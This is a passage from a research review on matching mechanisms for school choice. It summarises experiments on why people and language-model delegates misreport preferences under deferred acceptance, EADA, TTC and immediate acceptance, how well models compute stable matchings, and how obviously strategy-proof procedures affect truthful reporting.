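- In the Australian college admissions that Artemov, Che and He studied, the figure was 1–20%.

Most detected misreports were therefore harmless, as with the parents in Colchester, but a minority of applicants paid a high price for nothing.

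### Why people misreport

Confusion about the rules is the obvious explanation for untrue lists, but it can also produce true ones. Guillen and Veszteg (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in experimental matching markets*, tested this with a reversed version of DA that sends each application to the *lowest* school remaining on the list, so the best strategy is to submit one's true ranking backwards. The instructions for the two versions differed by only a few words. Under ordinary DA, 68% of participants played the best strategy. Under the reversed version, 16% did, and 31% still submitted their true ranking, which was now a mistake. Guillen and Veszteg conclude that about half of the truth-telling in such experiments comes from people who submit their true ranking by default, without understanding why it is the best strategy.

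The reversed mechanism is unusual, and people may find it harder to reason about even though they did about as well on a quiz about its steps. Still, the result suggests that neither a true list nor a passed quiz proves understanding. In the experiment with parents, 88% passed a quiz on the mechanism within ten minutes, which *Experimental School Choice with Parents* takes as evidence against gross misunderstanding. But someone can follow each step of DA without noticing that misreporting cannot help. People in that experiment who scored higher on a reasoning test were less truthful.

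Misreporting is also more common among people who expect rejection. In the Israeli match, applicants whom no program would accept were twice as likely to misreport about funding. Weak applicants might differ in other ways, so Hassidim and colleagues turned to a laboratory experiment by Shengwu Li. Participants in that experiment received a random signal of their priority before ranking prizes. The same person was about three times as likely to misreport with the worst signal as with the best. Misreporting was associated with an average loss of about a third of average earnings.

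Surveys suggest that applicants do this knowingly. In *Misunderstanding the Match*, Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2020) asked 140 students at one American medical school what would affect their rankings of residency programs, and 63% said their own perceived competitiveness would matter at least moderately.

Fack, Grenet and He (2019), in *Beyond Truth-Telling*, use "skipping the impossible" to mean leaving out a school where the applicant has no chance. They studied 1,590 applicants to 11 high schools in southern Paris, where students know their grades before they apply. Assuming that students got their favourite school among those open to them fitted the data better than assuming that they listed every school truthfully. Some students seemed to have left out the most selective schools because their chances were low. However, the Paris form limits the number of choices, so some omissions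 may have been good strategy.

A fear of disappointment would also make people with poor chances misreport. Meisner and von Wangenheim model applicants who compare the school they get with what they had expected, and for whom a loss weighs more than an equal gain. Suppose an applicant is certain of B, would prefer A, and has a chance $p$ of getting A if she lists it first. Write $v_A$ and $v_B$ for the values she places on the schools and $\Lambda$ for the extra weight she gives to losses. In their model, the true list is worth

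$$v_B + p\,(v_A - v_B)\,\big[1 - \Lambda(1-p)\big].$$

If A is worth 10, B is worth 6, $\Lambda$ is 2 and she has a 10% chance at A, the true list is worth 5.68. A list without A is worth 6, because she then expects B and gets it. With these values, she would list A only if her chance of getting it were above 50%.

Such an applicant has not made a mistake, because she cares about avoiding disappointment as well as about which school she gets. A delegate that put A back on her list would be acting against her wishes. But the evidence for loss aversion is mostly indirect. The model fits the finding that people with low priority misreport more, as do several other models. Li found that most mistakes vanished when participants chose in turn from the remaining prizes instead of submitting lists. That version is *obviously strategy-proof*, meaning that the worst result of choosing truthfully is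 at least as good as the best result of deviating. Choosing in turn makes the right choice easier to see, but it also removes the uncertainty that leads to disappointment, so Li's result fits both confusion and loss aversion. Meisner and von Wangenheim treat loss aversion as only part of the explanation, because some people respond to training and advice.

Distrust has the least support. The best evidence comes from an experiment on EADA, in which Cerrone and colleagues told participants that waiving a priority could not affect their own result. Only 52% agreed when they had to opt in, and 55% when they had to opt out. Some who refused said they wanted to check whether the promise was true. Cerrone and colleagues think distrust is a more likely explanation for these refusals than spite. People who doubt that promise may also doubt an official who says that a true list is best, but the experiment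 did not test this.

### Strategizing badly under immediate acceptance

People who misreport their preferences under immediate acceptance are often right to do so, but finding the best false list is much harder. Featherstone and Niederle (2016), in *Boston versus deferred acceptance in an interim setting*, tested this in a market small enough for participants to work out. Five students all preferred Gold, which paid 100 points, to Silver, which paid 67, and Silver to Bronze, which paid 25. Gold had two seats and the other schools had one each, so one student would get nothing. Three "Top" students had priority over two "Average" students at every school, and lotteries broke the ties.

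An Average student has no hope of Gold and should put Silver first. The Top students should all put Gold first, but one of them will be rejected, and by then Silver will be gone. If that student has listed Silver second, she wastes a round and may lose Bronze as well. Her best list is therefore Gold, Bronze, Silver, which she can find only by predicting what the Average students will do.

Under immediate acceptance, participants misreported, but even after repeated rounds with feedback they were generally far from a best response. Under DA they told the truth. Featherstone and Niederle then changed the preferences so that a true list was also the best response under immediate acceptance, provided that others were truthful. Truth-telling was then high under both mechanisms, with no statistically significant difference. People seem able to play an equilibrium in which everyone reports truthfully,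 even without strategy-proofness, but they mostly fail to play one that requires a particular misreport.

### What advice and explanations achieve

Telling people what to do works well when the advice is to be truthful. Hermstrüwer (2019), in *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms*, gave participants a description of the rules, advice on the best strategy, or both. Under DA, participants reached a stable matching about 30% of the time with the description alone, 100% with advice alone, and 87.5% with both.

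Hermstrüwer told each participant under immediate acceptance which kind of false list was best for someone in her position. This advice made participants less truthful but no more likely to submit the recommended list.

People also follow bad advice. Hermstrüwer cites an experiment by Guillen and Hing on TTC in which correct advice raised truth-telling and wrong advice lowered it. More truth-telling after advice therefore does not show that people understand the mechanism, because they may be trusting the adviser.

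Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, tried to improve understanding without recommending any strategy. Their 542 participants each played ten rounds of DA against three computerized rivals, after training that differed between groups. Some learned how DA works, step by step. Others learned only that it is strategy-proof, in ordinary textbook terms or through a *menu description*, which has two parts:

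1. The other participants' reports determine which places you could get. Your own list cannot change this menu.
2. You receive whichever place on the menu you ranked highest.

In the original market, for example, the reports for Ana and Cy leave Ben a menu of B and C. Nothing he submits can add A to it, and his true list gets him B, which he prefers to C. A participant who accepts both parts can see at once that a false list never helps, because it can only make the mechanism pick the wrong item from the menu.

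After the ten rounds, everyone took a test on what strategy-proofness implies.

| What participants learned | Average test score | Rate of true lists |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing about the mechanism | 54% | 48% |
| How DA works, traditional description | 56% | 56% |
| How DA works, menu description | 58% | 50% |
| That it is strategy-proof, textbook description | 62% | 53% |
| That it is strategy-proof, menu description | 71% | 59% |

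Three-quarters of participants who learned the traditional steps could work out a DA outcome correctly on their first attempt, but they scored barely higher on strategy-proofness than people who had learned almost nothing. The full menu description of DA did little better, probably because participants also had to learn a complicated procedure for calculating the menu. The short version, which omitted this procedure, worked best.

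Better understanding went with more truthful behaviour only above a threshold. Participants who scored below about 75% on the test submitted true lists around half the time, whatever their exact score. Most of those who scored above about 80% did so in 80–100% of rounds. People who do well on such a test may also be more careful in general, so the pattern does not prove that understanding caused the truthful play. But the short menu description moved more people into the high-scoring, truthful group than any other training did. Gonczarowski and colleagues found the same main results among Cornell students and among Americans recruited online, although the online group initially understood less and gained less from the explanations.

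## Experiments with markets of language-model delegates

Cerrone and colleagues found that people reported their preferences more truthfully under EADA than under DA. Hoshino and colleagues ran a very similar experiment with language models. Each market had five applicants and five receivers, and each receiver had one place. Each applicant's delegate was a separate model call that submitted one ranking. The delegate received its applicant's exact preferences, so every false report came from how the delegate responded to the mechanism rather than from misunderstanding a user.

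The delegates also saw everyone else's preferences and all the priorities. Hoshino and colleagues chose complete information because it makes manipulation easiest and so gives the mechanisms their hardest test. They ran 100 trials for every combination of:

- seven sets of market rules: DA, immediate acceptance, TTC, RSD, EADA with a compulsory priority waiver, and two forms of free negotiation;
- three settings: jobs, high schools and nurseries;
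- five sets of preferences and priorities, which they call profiles;
- two models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode switched off, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

That makes 21,000 trials but only five different markets, because the 100 trials in each condition repeat the same problem. The results show how consistently these models handle those five markets, but are much weaker evidence about other markets.

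The five profiles also differ a good deal in difficulty. In the first, every applicant has a different first choice, so true reports give everyone her favourite under all five mechanisms. In the second, no applicant can gain by misreporting under any mechanism as long as the others are truthful. The last three come from the experiment by Cerrone and colleagues. Each gives at least one applicant a profitable misreport under immediate acceptance, and the fourth and fifth also do so under EADA.

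### Truth-telling and outcomes under the five mechanisms

| Mechanism | Delegates' lists that were true | Trials with the outcome the mechanism is meant to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 95% on average in the fourth and fifth profiles | Stable in at least 86% in every condition |
| Random serial dictatorship | 99–100% | Efficient in at least 99% in every condition |
| Top trading cycles | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini | Efficient in 80–100% in most conditions, but in under 50% in some job-market ones |
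| EADA | 87% on average in the fourth and fifth profiles | Efficient in 60–100% in most conditions |
| Immediate acceptance | Lowest of the five | Efficient less often than under TTC or EADA |

In the fourth and fifth profiles, people had submitted true lists 55% of the time under DA and 64–70% of the time under EADA. The models were more truthful than people under both mechanisms but, unlike people, were more truthful under DA than under EADA. Hoshino and colleagues had predicted this difference between the mechanisms. They had also wrongly predicted that models would be less truthful than people under EADA, because a capable strategist should exploit a mechanism that is not strategy-proof.

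Matchings were stable more often than the truth-telling rate alone would suggest. Each delegate decided separately, so if 95% of lists are true, all five lists in a market are true in at most $0.95^5$, or about 77%, of trials. But the matching was stable in at least 86% of trials in every condition. Quite a few false lists must therefore have left the matching stable, as Ben's did when he left out a school that would have rejected him anyway.

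Misreporting made immediate acceptance, TTC and EADA less efficient. In the second and fourth profiles, where DA would also have been efficient under truthful reports, TTC and EADA produced efficient matchings significantly less often than DA did, even though DA does not generally guarantee efficiency.

The paper's appendix prints the same prompt for DA and EADA, including the steps that remove interrupters, which belong to EADA. This casts some doubt on the comparison between the two mechanisms, though it is probably a mistake in the appendix. If the delegates had received identical prompts, they should have been equally truthful under both mechanisms, but Hoshino and colleagues found a significant difference in almost every condition.

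### Misreports that paid and misreports that backfired

Under immediate acceptance, delegates that misreported usually got their applicants a better place than they would have had if everyone had been truthful. In the third profile, for example, if all five lists are true, four applicants get their first choices and applicant 5 gets her last. But applicant 5 has higher priority than applicant 3 at school 4, which is her fourth choice and his first. If her delegate ranks school 4 first, she gets it in the first round and moves up one place. Applicant 3 then finds every other popular place taken and drops four places to his last choice.

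Applicant 5's delegate was among those that misreported often. It could find this misreport by checking, for each school, whether its applicant outranked whoever was likely to apply there first. It did not need to run the mechanism to the end.

EADA also allows profitable misreports, but they are much harder to find. In the fourth profile, true reports give applicant 2 her third choice, school 2. Her delegate can get her first choice, school 5, by swapping her third and fourth choices, so that school 4 comes above school 2:

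1. Schools 5 and 1 reject applicant 2, as they would have done anyway. She then applies to school 4, where she has the highest priority, and displaces applicant 4.
2. Applicant 4 had already caused three other applicants to be turned away from school 4. Having now lost the place herself, she counts as an interrupter.
3. EADA deletes school 4 from applicant 4's list and runs DA again. Applicant 5 now gets school 4 and never applies to school 5, so applicant 2 keeps her place there.

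The plan works only if applicant 2 loses the place at school 4 that she appears to want. If applicants 1, 3 and 5 play safe by ranking first the schools they would have got under truthful reporting, applicant 4 causes no rejections at school 4. Applicant 4 is then not an interrupter, so EADA changes nothing. Applicant 2 is left at school 4, her fourth choice, although she would have got her third choice by reporting truthfully.

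In the experiment, misreports under EADA often left the applicant worse off, even in the two profiles where a profitable misreport existed. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the delegates may have misunderstood complicated rules or reasoned too elaborately about their rivals, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also compared each result with the outcome when every delegate was truthful, so some misreporting delegates may have done badly because of other delegates' false lists. Changing one list while holding the other four fixed would show how much each misreport helped or hurt the applicant.

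### Why the delegates usually told the truth

The high truth-telling rates under DA could have three explanations. The delegates may have inferred from the rules that misreporting could not help. They may have recognised the mechanism and followed the textbook advice to report truthfully. Or they may have submitted whatever preferences they received by default, as about half of the truthful people in Guillen and Veszteg's experiment seem to have done.

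Habit alone does not explain the results under immediate acceptance, where the delegates had the same kind of preference list and the same task but often misreported, mostly in ways that helped their applicants. A weaker version of the explanation is consistent with the results: a delegate reports truthfully unless something in the rules suggests danger. The description of immediate acceptance contains an obvious warning, that admissions are final at each step and filled places are no longer available. A delegate could react to that warning without understanding why truthful reporting is safe under DA.

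The results under TTC suggest that the delegates did not fully understand the mechanisms. Like DA, TTC is strategy-proof, but Gemini misreported more under TTC than under EADA, which is not. GPT-5.2 generally misreported less under TTC than under EADA. The wording may have contributed, because the TTC instructions, like those for immediate acceptance, stated that each round's admissions were permanent. A delegate that had learned to be cautious when admissions are final could have applied that caution to TTC, where it does not help. Hoshino and colleagues did not test this.

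The name of the market also affected the results, though it had no bearing on the best strategy. When the same game was called a job market, the truth-telling rate was about four percentage points lower on average than in the high-school and nursery versions, and efficient outcomes were about seven points rarer. The drop was mainly visible in GPT-5.2 and occurred even under DA, where that model's job markets were stable in roughly 85–95% of trials. Writing about job hunting is full of tactical advice, so the drop is consistent with the models drawing partly on associations from their training text rather than reasoning only from the rules.

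There is also direct evidence of recall. In the reasoning they gave with their answers, delegates named particular mechanisms and referred to dominant strategies, although the prompts had done neither. Hoshino and colleagues see this as an opportunity, and recommend that designers publish clear accounts of their mechanisms' properties so that models will learn from them and behave as intended.

A delegate can rely on recalled advice only if the mechanism matches the textbook version. It might recognise a district's procedure as DA and remember that truthful ranking is the best strategy, but that advice is incomplete if the form has room for only three schools. Guillen and Veszteg's reversed version of DA, in which the best report is the true ranking backwards, would be a good test of how far models rely on recall, since only a delegate that understood the rules, rather than just recognising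 DA, would reverse its list.

All three explanations predict the near-perfect truth-telling that Hoshino and colleagues observed under serial dictatorship, so that result does not help to separate them. The rule is short, textbooks recommend honesty, and nothing in the description suggests a trick. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) follows up the idea that simpler procedures help, in an experiment where language models also play students under DA.

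It seems most likely that the delegates recognised familiar cases and reacted sensibly to the obvious risk in immediate acceptance, but that their reasoning became unreliable when a mechanism required them to follow a long chain of consequences. Whether this weakness is likely to persist depends on how well models can run a matching procedure.

### Can models compute a matching?

To find the misreport in the EADA example, a delegate has to simulate the whole market. In *Matching Markets Meet LLMs*, Hosseini, Khanna and Singh (2025) tested seven models on the skills this requires. They generated 300 markets with 10, 20 or 50 participants on each side. Half had random preferences, and in the other half everyone on one side shared the same ranking, which leaves only one stable matching and makes it easier to find. Without running code, the models had to produce a stable matching, repair an unstable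 one, judge whether a matching was stable, and answer simple questions about the preference lists.

The table gives average success rates across all market sizes for five of the models. Llama is a basic model, and the others were trained to reason step by step.

| Model | Produce a stable matching | Repair an unstable matching | Judge stability | Read preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3% | 0.2% | 56.8% | 52.7% |
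| QwQ-32B | 35.7% | 28.0% | 75.1% | 96.9% |
| o3-mini | 58.0% | 57.5% | 86.7% | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.2% | 55.7% | 88.2% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.3% | 61.3% | 92.4% | 99.7% |

The models produced stable matchings far less often in larger markets. QwQ did so in 83% of markets with 10 participants on each side, 24% with 20 and none with 50. In the largest random markets, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8% of the time and the other six models never did.

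Hosseini and colleagues found that the models identified DA and its steps without being told, and that spelling out the steps made no qualitative difference. The models failed because they made mistakes when carrying out the steps. In a random market with 50 participants on each side, DA needs roughly 200 proposals, and for each one the model must find the next name on one list and compare two names on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average accuracy on simple questions about preferences was 99.67%. If it got each of the 400 steps right with that probability, it would complete them all without a mistake only about 27% of the time. Its accuracy on the longest lists was probably lower, so its actual success rate of 8% is not surprising.

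Repairing an unstable matching was no easier for the models than producing a stable one from scratch. With 50 participants on each side, no model repaired more than 4% of the matchings with just one blocking pair in random markets, or more than 28% in markets with a shared ranking. The models often introduced new blocking pairs while trying to remove the original one.

Judging stability was easier, but the models made systematic errors that matter for anyone who wants to use one to audit a match. The reasoning models were good at recognising matchings with many blocking pairs and much worse when there was only one or none. The basic models called most matchings unstable whether or not they were, because they reported blocking pairs that did not exist. They were right about 80% of the time on unstable matchings and 20% of the time on stable ones.

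Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned QwQ on worked solutions. This raised its success rate to 100% in markets with 10 or 20 participants on each side, but the rate stayed at zero with 50.

*Reasoning with Preference Constraints* (Fauchard, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in college admissions, where each college can have several places. It tested open-weight models on 369 problems with between 5 and 20 students. Performance fell as the number of students rose. On problems with 5 or 10 students, when the prompt assigned the model a role, QwQ gave a stable matching 92% of the time and the best stable matching for students 83% of the time. Llama, Mistral and smaller Qwen models without reasoning training gave a stable matching less than 6% of the time.

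Fauchard and colleagues also let models retry up to five times, with feedback on which requirements the last answer had failed. QwQ's stability rate rose to about 99%. The models without reasoning training stayed below 15% even when judged by their best attempts, and their last attempt was sometimes worse than an earlier one. This suggests that they benefited more from having several tries than from the feedback.

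These results help to explain the failed manipulations under EADA. A model that reasons at length can easily solve a market with five on each side, but Hoshino and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode off. The basic models tested in *Matching Markets Meet LLMs* could not reliably solve markets with ten on each side, and EADA may require several runs of DA in a row. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 might well have found the profitable misreport in the fourth profile. The 87% truth-telling rate under EADA, averaged over both models, may therefore partly reflect the models' limited skill rather than the mechanism's safety.

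### What code changes

A delegate that can write and run programs can execute the procedure in code instead of reasoning through each step. If it knows the other lists, it can write a short program that tries all 120 possible rankings of five schools under EADA and picks the one with the best result. DA is a standard algorithm that takes only a few lines of code, and Fauchard and colleagues included a Python version in one of their prompts.

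Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested the use of code on some harder matching problems. These problems included ties in the preferences. Ties allow stricter definitions of stability, under which some markets have no stable matching, so a model has to find a solution or recognise that there is none. Without code, the models they used (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters) also got worse as markets grew, even when a solution was certain to exist.

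When the prompt allowed the models to answer that no solution existed, they recognised more of the impossible cases but also gave that answer for many markets that did have a solution. Feedback barely helped here because it worked by pointing out a blocking pair in the proposed matching, and a model that answered that no solution existed had not proposed a matching.

Using code considerably improved the models' performance, though they did not write the efficient algorithms that exist for these problems. With 10 participants on each side, they checked every possible matching. In larger markets they switched to rough search methods, which often ran past the 20-minute limit with 50 on each side or led the models to conclude wrongly that there was no solution. For simpler questions that had a definite answer in the preference lists, code eliminated the errors caused by market size.

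All of these benchmarks asked for matchings rather than profitable misreports, so they are indirect evidence about manipulation. But finding a misreport under ordinary EADA is an easier programming task than the one with ties, because the delegate only has to run a known procedure many times. Newer models also outperform those in the benchmarks, so the failure rates probably overstate the difficulty today. If a delegate can run code and knows the other lists in a small market, the difficulty of computing a misreport no longer protects much against manipulation. In a large market, there are still too many possible rankings to try them all, although a delegate could concentrate on a few promising changes.

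Outside the laboratory, a lack of information is the main thing that would hold back a more capable delegate. Families do not share their lists with one another's delegates, and a program that relies on guesses can recommend a misreport that backfires, as applicant 2's does when her rivals play safe. Complete information was the most demanding test of incentives in the experiment by Hoshino and colleagues, but it also removed this uncertainty.

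Code did not help when the user's preferences were incomplete. For example, if a family says only that it prefers A to B and C to D, nobody can tell whether it prefers A to D. Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked the models many questions of this kind. On questions about partial rankings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to give an answer even when the preferences did not determine one. GPT-5.2 and the open-weight model often made the opposite mistake. They stopped searching too soon and said that two items could not be compared when the stated preferences implied an order.

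All four models also made an assumption when they compared bundles of items. If neither bundle was clearly better, they almost always chose the one with the best single item, even when the alternative contained 20 items, and they usually did not mention the assumption. When they could write code for such questions, every answer was wrong because they built the assumption into the program. A delegate that did this for a family would submit a complete ranking that included preferences the family had never expressed, and neither the mechanism nor a check of the code would detect them.

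### Markets without a central mechanism

Hoshino and colleagues also let the delegates find partners by negotiating in ordinary language. Receivers had delegates too in this experiment. In the passive version, the software paired applicants and receivers at random in each round. In the active version, each applicant's delegate chose whom to write to. An applicant's delegate could chat or make a formal application, and an accepted application was final. The market closed after 30 rounds or once everyone had a partner.

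Under random pairing, no condition produced stable matchings in more than 60% of trials or efficient ones in more than 46%. This was true even for the first profile, where applicants did not compete for their first choices. Acceptances were final, as they are in immediate acceptance, so a delegate that settled early could not move to a better partner who became available later.

Active negotiation did better, though most conditions still fell below 70% on both measures. Some conditions in the two easiest profiles were exceptions. In three conditions the matching was stable in 99% or 100% of trials, so DA had essentially no room to improve on it. In the second profile, GPT-5.2's negotiations were efficient in 84–93% of trials, sometimes more often than TTC or EADA, because needless misreports made those mechanisms less efficient there.

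The comparison favours the mechanisms in one respect, because the software gave them the receivers' true priorities and only the applicants' side could misreport. This is realistic for public schools whose priorities are set by law, but less so for the job-market setting, where in theory an employer's delegate with full information could profit from truncating its list under applicant-proposing DA. The 86% minimum for stability therefore does not apply to a market in which delegates act for both sides.

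*From Preference to Reciprocity* (Fan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger market without a central mechanism. It simulated 50 men and 50 women in a Chinese marriage market, with ages, incomes and other characteristics based on survey data. A language model scored how desirable each person would find each possible partner, following evidence from a Chinese study of mate choice, and these scores served as the true preferences.

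In the decentralized version, an agent meets a random selection of candidates and considers only those it prefers to its current partner, without knowing who would accept. In the most elaborate design, it estimates each candidate's chance of accepting from the results of its own earlier proposals, multiplies that by how much it would gain, and proposes to the candidate with the highest product. The estimate includes a bonus for uncertainty so that the agent also learns about unfamiliar candidates. A new match breaks up any temporary matches the two partners already had, and each temporary couple has a 5% chance of becoming permanent at the end of each period.

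Fan and colleagues compared this with several alternatives over 50 runs. In one alternative, they gave a language model all the rankings and asked it directly for a matching.

| Method | Mutual welfare | Blocking pairs | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 54.87 | 0 | 873 |
| Language model given all rankings | 54.63 | 9.4 | none |
| Decentralized, random choice among preferred candidates | 55.24 | 38.0 | 13,782 |
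| Decentralized, largest gain first | 55.92 | 17.6 | 16,753 |
| Decentralized, gain weighted by chance of acceptance | 56.01 | 16.3 | 16,592 |

The matching that a language model produces directly has the lowest welfare of the five and still averages more than nine blocking pairs. This fits the earlier finding that models perform poorly with 50 participants on each side. A district that used a model to produce its assignment would give up the guarantee of stability that a simple program provides.

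The decentralized methods gave slightly higher welfare than DA, by about 2% at best, partly because the agents acted on how much they liked each candidate, while DA uses only how they ranked the candidates. But the decentralized methods produced unstable matchings and needed about 19 times as many proposals. The average of 16 blocking pairs is small next to the 2,500 possible pairs, but even one would count as a failure by the standard Hoshino and colleagues used. Learning who would accept added little to the simpler rule of pursuing the largest gain first.

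This experiment tests search but not truthful reporting, because the agents had no way to misreport preferences to a mechanism. The same language-model scores guided the agents' choices and measured their welfare, so if the scores misrepresent what people want, the welfare figures will not reflect the error.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether experience helps an agent find a better partner, as the provider of a widely used delegate might hope. They gave one man at a time the acceptance estimates learned in earlier simulated markets, while everyone else started without any. Of the 50 men, 11 got a better partner on average, 13 got a worse one, and 26 saw no change. When all the men started with pooled knowledge, they made about 4% fewer proposals, but average welfare barely changed, from 55.84 to 55.71. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the market being two-sided, because women can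 still reject a man who predicts their responses better, and men with the same information compete for the same women.

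## Experiments on how the rules are presented to language models

Hoshino and colleagues found that delegates became slightly less truthful when the same game was called a job market, so presentation can matter to language models even when incentives do not change. A district could try to make delegates more truthful by replacing the ranking form with a series of simple questions, or by keeping the form and adding a sentence explaining why it is safe to submit a true list. Economists developed both methods for people, and recent experiments have tried them on language models.

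### Obvious strategy-proofness

Under DA, Ben can do no better than report truthfully. To see this for himself, though, he would have to compare his true list with each false one under every set of reports the others might submit. *Obvious strategy-proofness* (OSP), which Shengwu Li proposed in 2017, makes this case-by-case comparison unnecessary. Write $h$ for the point where truthful and deviating play first differ, and $R(h)$ for the reports by others that are still possible there. At every such point, the worst result of truth must be at least as good as the best result of deviating:

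$$\min_{r \in R(h)} u_i(\text{truth}, r) \;\ge\; \max_{r' \in R(h)} u_i(\text{deviation}, r').$$

Ordinary strategy-proofness requires truthful reporting to do at least as well as deviating when the other participants' reports are held fixed. Obvious strategy-proofness (OSP) is stricter, because it requires the worst possible result of truthful reporting to be at least as good as the best possible result of deviating.

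Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, explains the idea with two auctions that should give the same result. In a sealed second-price auction, a bidder who values the item at $40 might be tempted to bid $50, because a $40 bid could win nothing while a $50 bid could win the item cheaply. She has to work out that $40 would also have won whenever the price was below $40. In an ascending auction, the price rises until one bidder remains. At a price of $30, she cannot lose money by staying in and planning to leave at $40, while leaving now certainly gains her nothing. She can see the right choice without thinking about her rivals' bids. In one laboratory study that Li describes, the price matched the theoretical prediction in 76% of ascending auctions and at most 20% of sealed ones.

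Whether a mechanism is OSP therefore depends on how it collects preferences as well as on the assignment it produces. Random serial dictatorship is OSP if people choose in turn, but not if they submit lists in advance. In Li's experiment, with four players and four prizes, 93% of games ended in the truthful outcome when people chose in turn, compared with 64% when they submitted lists.

DA with ranking forms fails the test. Ben's true list (A, B, C) gets him only B if Ana takes A, while the false list (A, C, B) gets him A if Ana goes elsewhere. The false list's best case is therefore better than the true list's worst case, even though swapping B and C never helps him under any fixed set of reports from the others.

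### Why deferred acceptance generally lacks it

Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015), in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*, proved that, in general, no series of questions can both produce the DA matching and be OSP. Their proof uses three schools with the same priorities as in the original market of Ana, Ben and Cy, and allows each applicant only two possible rankings.

| Applicant | One possible ranking | The other |
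|---|---|---|
| Ana | C, B, A | B, A, C |
| Ben | A, C, B | C, B, A |
| Cy | B, A, C | A, C, B |

Any procedure must include a question that distinguishes between an applicant's two possible rankings. The market looks the same from each applicant's position, so suppose that Ana gets the first such question and that her true ranking is B, A, C.

- If she answers truthfully, she may end up at A. This happens if Ben reports C, B, A and Cy reports B, A, C. Ben takes C, Cy outranks her at B, and she moves to A.
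- If she answers as though her ranking were C, B, A, she may end up at B. This happens if Ben and Cy both report A, C, B. Ben keeps the seat at A, Cy moves to C and displaces Ana, and she moves to B.

Ana prefers B to A, so the best result of lying is better than the worst result of telling the truth. But she would not gain by lying in either case, because in the first the lie would have sent her to C, her last choice, and in the second the truth would also have got her B. She can see this only by working through the cases separately, which OSP is supposed to make unnecessary. Restricting applicants to two rankings each can only make OSP easier to achieve, so the result also holds when any ranking is possible.

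The same problem arises in any larger market where three of the schools rank three of the applicants in this pattern. If priorities are random, a large market almost certainly contains the pattern. No other stable mechanism avoids the problem, because only DA is both stable and strategy-proof for applicants. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski infer that better explanations may not prevent mistakes under DA, and that participants' trust in the organizers is therefore important.

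An OSP version does exist if the priorities are *acyclic*. With one seat per school, a cycle consists of three applicants $a$, $b$, $c$ and two schools $s$, $t$ such that

$$a \succ_s b \succ_s c \quad\text{and}\quad c \succ_t a.$$

The original market has a cycle, because school A ranks Ana, Ben and Cy in that order, while school B ranks Cy above Ana. Without cycles, the applicants fall into successive groups of one or two. Every school ranks earlier groups above later ones, and schools can disagree only about the order within a pair.

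Few school systems would meet this condition. It is enough to create a cycle if each of two schools ranks the two children who live nearby above the two who live near the other school. Thomas (2020), in *Classification of Priorities Such That Deferred Acceptance is Obviously Strategyproof*, identified exactly which other priorities allow an OSP version of DA and found very few. Where the priorities over a set of applicants contain a cycle, all but two of the schools must rank those applicants identically, and the other two can differ from that order only by swapping adjacent applicants. Thomas had hoped to find useful new cases and concluded that designers need a different definition of simplicity.

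### Replacing the form with yes/no questions

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes tested the OSP version of DA on language models, in markets with four students, four schools and one seat per school. The schools always had these priorities:

| School | Priorities |
|---|---|
| W | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| X | 2, 1, 3, 4 |
| Y | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| Z | 2, 1, 4, 3 |

Every school ranks students 1 and 2 ahead of students 3 and 4, so there is no cycle. The procedure, which Ashlagi and Gonczarowski designed, works as follows:

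1. Student 1 has top priority at W and Y. The software asks her whether W is her favourite of the remaining schools and, if not, whether Y is. If she says yes to either, she gets that school and leaves.
2. If she says no to both, student 2 answers the same questions about X and Z.
3. As soon as one of the two leaves, the other has top priority everywhere and picks any remaining school.
4. If both say no every time, each prefers a school where the other has priority. They cannot want the same school, so both get their favourites.
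5. Students 3 and 4 divide the last two schools in the same way.

Suppose student 1 likes X best and W second. If she truthfully says no to W, at worst student 2 takes X and she can still pick W. If she falsely says yes, she gets W, so the worst result of telling the truth is as good as the best result of lying. The experiment's prompt slightly overstated this guarantee. It told students who answered no that they would continue with all the remaining schools, but another student could take one of them before their next turn.

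Zhu and colleagues chose four older models because they still made mistakes, and ran about 50 markets per condition with each. A separate model call acted for each student and received that student's exact ranking and priority at each school, but not the other students' preferences. It also received a line about which schools most applicants seemed to favour. This information is irrelevant to the best report, but it gives a delegate something to strategize about.

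| Model | Ranking error with ordinary forms | Wrong decisions in the yes/no version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.8% | 16 of 194 (8.2%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.6% | 0 of 179 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 0 of 188 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.6% | 3 of 210 (1.4%) |

The two columns use different units. A full list puts six pairs of schools in order, giving six chances to find an error. A student who says yes to the first question has named one school and ordered no pairs. The software recorded a ranking error of zero for such students, and a false answer might never show up in the partial ranking. All four models therefore had a recorded error of zero in the yes/no version, although two of them gave wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues counted the wrong decisions separately and do not conclude that the yes/no version reduced errors. Gemini's results are encouraging, since it had the highest error with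 forms but made no mistakes in 179 yes/no decisions, while Claude's results give no sign of improvement.

In 13 of its 16 errors, Claude refused the student's favourite school. The effect of such an error depends on which student makes it. If student 1 wrongly refuses W, she can still pick it later, before student 2 can take it. If student 2 wrongly refuses X and student 1 also wants X, student 1 picks first and takes it. Student 2 then forms a blocking pair with X.

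### Adding a few sentences to the rules

Changing the procedure may be impractical, and a district with cyclic priorities usually has no OSP version to adopt. Zhu and colleagues therefore also ran experiments that kept the ordinary ranking form and changed only the prompt's wording. They organized many of these prompts around three demands that Li says a mechanism can place on people: thinking through what others might do, planning one's own later moves, and reasoning about what others believe.

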